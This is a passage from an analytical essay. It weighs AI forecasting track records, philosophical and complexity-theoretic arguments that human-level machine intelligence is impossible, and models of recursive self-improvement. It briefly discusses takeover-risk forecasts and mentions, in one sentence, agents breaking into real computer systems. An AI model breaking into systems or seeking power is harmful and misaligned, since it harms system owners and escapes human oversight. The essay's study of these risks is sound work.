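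Participants expected machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Both rules benefited from the many questions about things that change slowly or rarely happen, so the second rule's result offers only limited support for Kurzweil's practice of extending trends.

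### Brooks marks his own predictions

Few sceptics have made predictions that can be scored, but Rodney Brooks has. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. For each item he gave a year by which it would happen, a year before which it would not happen, or "not in my lifetime".

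Many readers thought Brooks's list of predictions was gloomy in 2018. In his yearly reviews, he has reported that when he was wrong, he was mostly too optimistic, especially about vehicles and rockets. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as a success for that forecast, though he admits he had expected a different technique until they took off. Other predictions remain open, including one that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

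Brooks deserves credit for publishing dates for his predictions, but he also judges whether they came true, and "the next big thing" is open to wide interpretation. Kurzweil marked his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and found 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who marked the same predictions for Armstrong judged fewer than half correct.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts for very capable AI run from next year to the next century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters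 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's comparison of its own staff with the American public.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
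| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
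| Same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | Same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The wording accounts for some of the spread. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can presumably do every job, yet the AI researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful desk work, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. Its median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century at all. Combining the experts' two median answers gives, roughly,

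0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

which is a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Anthropic's 91 percent is a different kind of number, because it counts people and not probability. Staff who each thought a Nobel-level discovery only slightly more likely than not could all have answered yes.

The AI Futures Project and the panel describe fairly similar machines but still disagree about when they will arrive. The project gives about a 50 percent chance of having them before 2028. The panel's experts give a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming AGI arrives this century.

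The panel answered before the autumn's mathematics results, and some of its short-term forecasts already looked low. It also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks on which a model still succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

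Lifland and colleagues have erred in both directions. Their group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. By December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo brought his date forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as they now believe it is. Because these forecasts have shifted by years within twelve months, even the latest ones should have wide error bars.

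Those forecasts rest mainly on a METR report about Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the company redacted the most important evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks its models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50 percent, though not far below.

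People in the field may expect more from AI because they know more, because they work among believers, or because their company's value depends on it. In the Anthropic survey, staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But up to 40 percent of the public thought AI would never manage some of the tasks, compared with at most 2 percent of staff. Private knowledge of today's models therefore can't explain much of the gap, though staff may know more about how fast the models are improving. Public opinion is also shifting. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that in a second poll in September, 44 percent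 of the public expected the Nobel-level discovery.

### Which predictions people remember

Sceptics quote Simon's twenty-year prediction in their books, and enthusiasts quote Hut's hundred-year one in their talks. Few people remember David Levy, a Scottish chess master who bet two AI researchers in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978. The program Deep Thought beat him decisively in 1989, but his prediction about a machine's limits had a deadline and had come true.

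Correct predictions that machines won't do something are easy to forget because nothing happens when they come true. A prediction that machines will never do something also can't be confirmed, since a machine could still do it later. The list of refuted predictions will therefore grow even if most such predictions hold. Enthusiasts have the opposite problem, because every missed date is an event that somebody can write about. In January 2026, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026) followed The Guardian in reporting that Kokotajlo had changed his mind about *AI 2027*, though he and his colleagues had called the scenario only one possibility. Ten months later he was expecting 2027 again.

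People also tend to revisit the forecasts that turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalls that Kokotajlo wrote a forecast in 2021 that reads like a slightly garbled history of the next four years. The forecast was remarkable, but the post's writer is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, and many other people published forecasts in 2021 that nobody has reason to revisit.

Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis wasn't chosen after the fact because it turned out to be easy for machines, since people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously capable AI. Bostrom's use of it as an example in *Superintelligence* supports his argument. But Hofstadter had also named chess in advance as a sign of general intelligence, and it was a poor one. Understanding AI raises the same doubt about mathematics, where a computer can check every step, and describes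 hypothetical models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

### From capability to takeover

The record is strong evidence against confident claims that machines will not manage some well-defined task. It supports the first of the five claims, that machines can equal or exceed human intelligence, but doesn't prove it, because a machine may pass every test people have devised and still lack abilities those tests don't cover. The second claim is that this will happen soon. The forecasting errors of the past few years suggest that the panel's dates may be too late, but they don't show by how much.

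Nobody has a comparable record on whether machines will seek power and get it. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Knowing who was right about the olympiad doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

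In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would bring the two sides together sooner. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

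Waiting a few years also does little to show which group is right. If the worried group had spread its 20 percent risk evenly over the years to 2100, it would have given the world about a 99 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2026, and the sceptics would have given it almost 100 percent.

A few people have made forecasts about AI takeover that can be checked much sooner. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as saying in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI most. If no such disaster has happened by May 2027, that will count against anyone who was nearly certain of one, but much less against Christiano, who gave no number.

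## Arguments that human-level machine intelligence is impossible

If machines can never match human intelligence, the first of the five claims is false, and so is every forecast of when they will, including the most cautious. Machines would continue to outperform people at particular tasks without equalling them in general. Landgrebe and Smith make the most ambitious attempt to show that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. Other sceptics base their arguments on computers' lack of a body, the difficulty of learning human behaviour from examples, or a theorem about the limits of formal logic.

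### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher. They published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In a later journal symposium, they answered their critics and wrote that ChatGPT had changed nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes their claim that a solution is out of reach "for a priori reasons of mathematics", which would mean that more data and faster chips can't help.

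*In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to the symposium, summarises their position. Human intelligence develops from a complex world and for a complex world. Mathematics can't fully capture that world or our behaviour in it, and a digital computer can execute only what mathematics captures. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks the book's argument into numbered premises, which come down to these:

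1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the first premise is in tension with the book's definition of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith count an AI as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds ours, or if it can cope with the problems in our surroundings about as adequately as we do. A machine that coped by some method unlike the brain's would meet the second condition. They reject this possibility because they think any engineered device needs the same kind of predictive model, so most of the argument depends on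 their claims about models.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a "logic system" if we can predict its behaviour with logic and an extended form of Newton's mathematics. In their view, every machine is a logic system. The solar system comes close to being one if we consider only how gravity moves its bodies. A nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex system. Complex systems have up to seven properties that logic systems lack.

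| Property | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | The system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of part appear | A language acquires words that its speakers' grandparents never used |
| Element-dependent interactions | How parts affect each other depends on what kind of part they are | An enzyme acts on a few kinds of molecule, while gravity acts on anything with mass |
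| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once, and we can't separate their effects | Blood flow depends on gravity and on electrical forces between molecules |
| Non-ergodic | Averages don't show how a single case will develop | The coin game described below |
| Driven | Energy keeps flowing in, so the system doesn't settle into equilibrium | A body that stops taking in energy dies |
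| Context-dependent | The boundary with the surroundings shifts, and the behaviour shifts with it | A remark that is funny in a pub may be an insult at a funeral |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails | The weather more than about two weeks ahead |

Non-ergodicity is the least familiar of these. Imagine a game in which each player starts with $100 and tosses a coin 100 times. Heads increases the player's money by 50 percent, and tails reduces it by 40 percent. Averaged over all possible players, the money grows by 5 percent a toss, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. A player with ordinary luck gets 50 heads and 50 tails. The two calculations give very different results:

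average over all players: $100 × 1.05^100 ≈ $13,150

player with 50 heads and 50 tails: $100 × (1.5 × 0.6)^50 ≈ $0.52

A handful of players win enormous sums and pull up the average, while most lose nearly everything. In an ergodic system, the average over many cases at one moment matches the average over one case's long history, but here the two are very different. A player who used the average across players to predict their own fortune would probably be ruined.

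But the game also shows that a non-ergodic system can be easy to model, since we have just modelled it in two lines. Chaos doesn't rule out a model either. A program that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3000001 bear no useful relation after about 25 steps. Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex, which can't be right if complex systems are supposed to be impossible to model mathematically.

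The argument is stronger when the properties combine. The odds in the coin game stay fixed, whereas a person's surroundings, habits and vocabulary keep changing, so a model fitted to last year's behaviour may fail this year. Another part of the argument is that human behaviour can depend on the distant past and not only on the last step or two. LLMs already partly overcome that difficulty, because they can take account of many thousands of earlier words when producing the next one.

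### Rapaport: present methods or all methods?

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects that the book uses "cannot" in two senses. It may mean that no existing mathematics is sufficient, or that no mathematics ever could be. The book's conclusion requires the second sense, but its evidence concerns the first. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith write of "any existing form of mathematics" and "any known type of mathematical model".

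In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but they offer no comparable proof. They say that modelling complex systems would take a discovery greater than the calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton could have said much the same about the calculus.

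In their reply to him, Landgrebe and Smith trace the limit to the foundations of our mathematical skills, which they think are almost certainly biological. They say we can describe regularities but not irregularities. That may be true, but it is a claim about human brains that would need evidence from biology, and no longer an a priori truth of mathematics. It also wouldn't obviously apply to machines that do mathematics.

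Rapaport also objects that an imperfect model may be enough. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have never had it. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, and that Rapaport uses the word in one form or another 33 times. They say we don't know how to model, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. This is a fair description of our ignorance about parrots, but Rapaport's first objection still applies, because not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that nobody can. Landgrebe and Smith also argue in their book that approximations must fail because their errors grow exponentially, but this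 would matter only if the machine had to track a particular brain.

### Simon: which hurricane?

The philosopher Jonathan Simon argues that chaos in the brain wouldn't rule out AGI, because an AGI wouldn't have to match any particular brain exactly. Chaos may prevent meteorologists from predicting exactly where a hurricane will come ashore, but they can still simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hopes to survive as an upload may need a copy of their own mind, but an AGI only needs to be roughly the right kind of mind. Identical twins can't predict each other's thoughts, and that doesn't make either less intelligent. Simon also doubts that a healthy brain is fully chaotic.

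Simon accuses Landgrebe and Smith of confusing a model with the thing it represents. They hold that a logic system can adequately model only another logic system. Simon points to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, producing patterns that grow, collide and reproduce. Weather programs are a more practical example, since they run on ordinary computers and represent an atmosphere that has most of the seven properties.

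Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs mimic some aspects of a complex system's output without becoming complex systems. The difference is obvious for weather, because a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. It is much less obvious for intellectual work, where the output is often all we want, and a simulated proof with no mistakes is a real proof.

Simon also argues that Landgrebe and Smith face a dilemma over what counts as coping with complex systems. People live among such systems, including stock markets and storms, and get by with rough and often mistaken ideas of how they work. If that counts as coping, a machine with rough models could cope too, but if coping requires models that Landgrebe and Smith would call adequate, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the argument Simon attacks is flawed but say that it isn't theirs. In their view, people cope because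 human intelligence is universal and the brain is not a computer. This reply depends on the claim that no computer could have such an ability, which they still have to prove.

### Schulz and Hastings: what counts as a machine?

Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings, two other contributors to the symposium, think that Landgrebe and Smith define machines too narrowly. They argue that people might one day make artefacts that evolve, and that these could acquire abilities nobody designed. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is close to science fiction. They hold that a machine is a logic system that people plan for an intended purpose, and that its designers fix in advance the range of states it can be in. In their view, even a device not yet invented would be a logic system.

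A definition this strong makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting. Suppose a laboratory grew an intelligent system from cultured nerve cells. Landgrebe and Smith could keep their thesis by saying that the system wasn't a machine, but anyone worried about what it might do would have just as much reason to worry.

### Training without a theory

The same issue arises with LLMs, which contain no living cells. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can build a system to specification only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behavior. The companies that train LLMs have no such model. Their engineers know every step of the training procedure, but they have to test the trained LLM to find out whether it can translate Finnish or repair a program.

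Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding that engineers can build things without a mathematical theory of how they work. In their reply to Schulz and Hastings, they write that engineers need some way of testing a machine, but that it need not be mathematical, and that there is no mathematical model of how a tyre slows a car or an aircraft. Landgrebe compared the design of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to alchemy, because its makers tried different data and network designs until something worked. He also called it an achievement "at the very apex of human culture". If people can build such a program by a method like alchemy, the lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't show that they can't build an intelligent machine.

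This undermines the argument's key premise. Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that a trained model captures only the regular patterns in its data, while complex systems keep producing situations the data don't contain. They apply this to conversation. If each remark allowed 1,000 sensible replies, there would be a trillion possible conversations after four replies, too many for anyone to collect examples of them all.

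But Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and AlphaGo did not need examples of them all either. According to Fjelland, it began with about 150,000 games by competent human players and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its success shows that we can't tell from the number of possibilities whether a system will fail on those it hasn't seen. That depends on how well it generalises, which has to be tested by experiment. Go's fixed rules make generalising easier than it is in conversation, but LLMs now handle conversation well too. This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, though they deny that LLMs have mastered it.

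Astral Codex Ten draws a less comforting conclusion from the same premises. People build things they don't understand all the time. If nobody can predict a complex system mathematically, we may be able to build intelligent machines but never formally guarantee that they are safe.

### Scheler's novel situations

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the German philosopher Max Scheler. By this definition, an organism behaves intelligently when it responds suddenly, without trial and error, and in a meaningful and appropriate way to a situation that is new to both it and its species. They say ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, and AlphaGo can't solve problems that are new to it.

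Scheler's definition covers only living organisms, so it excludes machines automatically. The question is more interesting if we ignore that restriction and consider the open problems in mathematics that AI systems have solved this year. Nobody had written down a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so no model could have found one in its training data, and in that sense the situation was new. A defender could answer that proving a theorem is a familiar task, and that the models recombined methods from papers they had learned from. But human mathematicians also use methods they have learned, and if that keeps a proof from being novel, hardly any human proof is novel.

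The machines clearly fail Scheler's requirement that intelligent behaviour do without trial and error, since they try many approaches and discard most of them, but people also work this way. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a gap and needed another year to repair it. His proof would not count as intelligent behaviour by Scheler's standard, but a parrot getting at a nut by sudden insight would. The definition describes a real ability, but other abilities also matter when we ask whether machines can do what people do.

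Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a program's builders deserve the credit for its creativity, just as people deserve the credit for Cologne Cathedral. That is reasonable, but who gets the credit doesn't affect what the program can do. Their strongest example is childcare. They say no machine could look after young children in a playground, where something unexpected happens every few minutes and a mistake can't be undone. They are right about present machines, and success in mathematics doesn't show when that will change.

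### "Not in the world"

In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began to argue that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no culture. He drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that we understand what a hammer is because we grew up among people who use hammers and learned to handle them ourselves.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning we have it but can't put it into words. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall left turns the handlebars left, and so stays up by following a series of slight curves. For a given lean, the sharpness of each curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it wouldn't make anybody ride better. Dreyfus concluded that programmers could never write such knowledge as rules for a computer.

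He was right about the programs of his day, which followed rules that people had written. Neural networks learn from examples instead. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handles a kind of tacit knowledge, since even expert players often can't say why a move looks right. But he argues that Go belongs to an idealised world of fixed rules, and that computers will never understand our world because they are not in it.

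Fjelland supports this with tests of chatbots. At a 2008 contest, a judge asked one, "If we take each other's hand, whose hand am I holding?" It replied with something about living in eternity. Fjelland later put much the same question to Mitsuku, which won the contest five times. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb, as Fjelland says any child could. Current chatbots easily answer correctly and can explain that the question sounds silly because it already contains the answer.

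Fjelland's other test, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, is whether a machine can represent causal knowledge and answer questions about it as easily as a three-year-old. Fjelland thinks that no computer can, because neural networks find only correlations, and finding causes requires intervening in the world. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 92 percent of questions correctly on a test of counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. They also found that LLMs made unpredictable mistakes, and a model may answer some causal questions by recalling what people have written about similar cases.

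Recall can't explain how agents repair software. An agent changes one line of a program, leaves the rest unchanged, runs the program again and checks whether the fault is gone. This is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", the rule that Fjelland himself quotes for identifying causes. The agents that broke into real computer systems last summer were also intervening in the world, regardless of how much they understood about it.

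A defender of Dreyfus could say that the agent only behaves as if it understood. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a version of this case against a commentary in Nature that declared AGI already here. Salvaggio argues that engineers design LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so treating that language as evidence of thought is circular. For example, a model can write about police brutality without ever having felt a baton in its back. But Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

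The concession matters because the takeover claim is about what machines can do. A system that planned as if it understood people could outwit them even if it understood nothing. The argument from the body is stronger where a task requires a body, or where only someone with first-hand experience can speak with authority.

It is unclear how much bodily experience even people need to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent decades trying to give computers common sense, cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was born blind, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet she was highly intelligent and had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world. That is true, but if so little bodily experience is enough, it is harder to be sure that a machine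 with cameras and wheels could never have enough.

### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a team of cognitive and computer scientists offers a proof that doesn't depend on claims about bodies or complex systems (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, but argue that no practical method could learn to reproduce it from data.

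They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including those nobody has yet invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing a behaviour a human might choose. In symbols, for a random situation s,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains the human-like ones for that situation, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 5 percent of the time, so a program that succeeded 6 percent of the time could pass. Dr Ingenia's method needs only a modest probability of finding such a program.

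The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle. You receive pairs, each consisting of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed: either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on the pairs and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, you would know that the perfect program existed. But Hirahara proved in 2022, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. So Dr Ingenia's method can't exist unless a computer can also solve all those problems quickly.

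The result therefore assumes that no fast algorithm, even one that can make random choices, solves all such problems. Most computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that AI systems refuted in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Hirahara mentions that hypothesis only when describing other people's earlier results.

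The refutation weakens what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. They write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an astronomical amount of resources. NP-hardness, together with the assumption, implies only that the work grows faster than any fixed power of n. It could grow like n^(log₂ n), which for n = 100 is about 2 × 10^13 steps, or five and a half hours for a computer that does a billion steps a second. If it grew like 2^n, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. The theorem doesn't establish which growth rate is closer to the truth, or how large n is for a human being.

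Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic flaw. The informal description of Dr Ingenia's task concerns human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any pattern of data that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, but nobody had claimed that one could, and computer scientists had long known that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

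Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit such structure, just as image-recognition networks exploit the tendency of nearby parts of a picture to belong together. Guerzhoy shows that ignoring this structure leads to false conclusions. If one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify them, although machines have done so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

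One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable, since a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy gives the example of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the messages, but neither could another person, and we don't consider people unintelligent because they can't break a perfect code.

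Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-level intelligence is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. The van Rooij paper is still a good answer to the argument that because the mind is a computation, engineers are bound to reproduce it soon.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He also showed how to construct such a statement from the rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, because a machine that follows the rules can't prove the statement, while we can see that it is true. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books and concluded that human understanding must involve physical processes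 that no computer can simulate.

The standard answer is that we can see the statement is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. We wouldn't know that about rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Experts have been wrong about much simpler rules. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that Lucas has a similar limitation, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The rest of us can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes from this that we are a different kind of being from Lucas.

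### Turing's and Chalmers's case for possibility

Turing answered the argument from Gödel before Lucas made it. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he wrote that although any particular machine has limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that machines could think, and spent much of the paper on objections.

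One objection that Turing answered resembles Landgrebe and Smith's. It holds that a digital computer can't mimic the nervous system, because the computer moves in discrete steps while the nervous system varies continuously. Turing considered a simpler continuous machine, which calculates with varying physical quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. It might give π as 3.13 on one occasion and 3.15 on another. A digital computer couldn't predict which answer the machine would give, but it could choose among the likely answers with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Simon makes the same reply with his example of hurricanes.

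Turing also suggested that people could build an intelligent machine without first understanding an adult mind, by writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Present-day AI training differs from raising a child in many ways, but it fits his description well.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers offered two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. Landgrebe and Smith reject the first two steps. If the brain uses processes that no computer can simulate, as Penrose believes, engineers might still be able to use them in an artificial system.

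Chalmers's other argument is harder for Landgrebe and Smith to answer. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or a mathematical model of the brain, so people, who can plan, copy and test, should be able to produce it too unless something stops them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that evolution took place in an immensely complex system that no engineer can reproduce. That would be a good objection to a plan to rerun evolution in a computer, but it doesn't rule out a shorter route. People invented the camera, for example, without repeating the long evolution of the eye.

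The argument doesn't establish how long the shorter route would take. Chalmers thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but wrote that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

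## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

Chalmers expected AI to advance much faster after reaching human level, because a machine as able as its designers could take over their work. This is the third of the five claims, and much of the alarm depends on it. If machines improve slowly, people have time to notice problems and respond.

### Good's argument and two refinements

Good published the original argument in 1965. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the passage before attacking it. Written out as premises, it goes:

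1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Each machine could design a better one and the total improvement could still be small. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gain halves each time. However long this continues, the machines never become more than about 21 percent better than the first.

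Chalmers closed this gap in 2010 by adding a premise about the size of the gains, which he called the proportionality thesis:

1. People will build a machine as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. Any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. So the gains don't shrink, and the series leads to a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

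He allowed that something might prevent this, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Even if nothing does, steady gains need not be fast. At 10 percent a generation, machines would take 73 generations to become a thousand times better, or 73 years if each generation takes a year.

Bostrom dealt with speed in *Superintelligence*. He called the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, optimisation power. He called the system's resistance to improvement recalcitrance, and related the two like this:

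rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

His argument then needs only a few steps:

1. Once a system contributes to its own design, optimisation power rises with its intelligence.
2. Recalcitrance will stay low, or fall, for a sustained period.
3. So the system's intelligence will grow faster and faster.

In his worked example, people's steady effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months until the system contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. From that point, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The example assumes that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve.

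### How long each doubling takes

A simpler model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that software does all the research on improving AI software, and that the number of computers stays fixed. Call the software twice as good when the same computers get through twice as much research in a month. Let r be the number of times its quality doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes

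2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, but the software now works twice as fast, so we divide by 2. The table assumes a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | 40 months |
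| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | 1,000 years |

With r = 2, all the doublings, including the first, fit within about 41 months, since 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41. By then the software would be infinitely good, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

It also leaves out a lot. Companies keep buying chips, which would speed up the doublings, but experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, which would slow them down. Physics limits what a given set of computers can do, so r can't stay above 1 forever. People still do much of the research, so the feedback is only partial.

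### Do ideas get harder to find fast enough?

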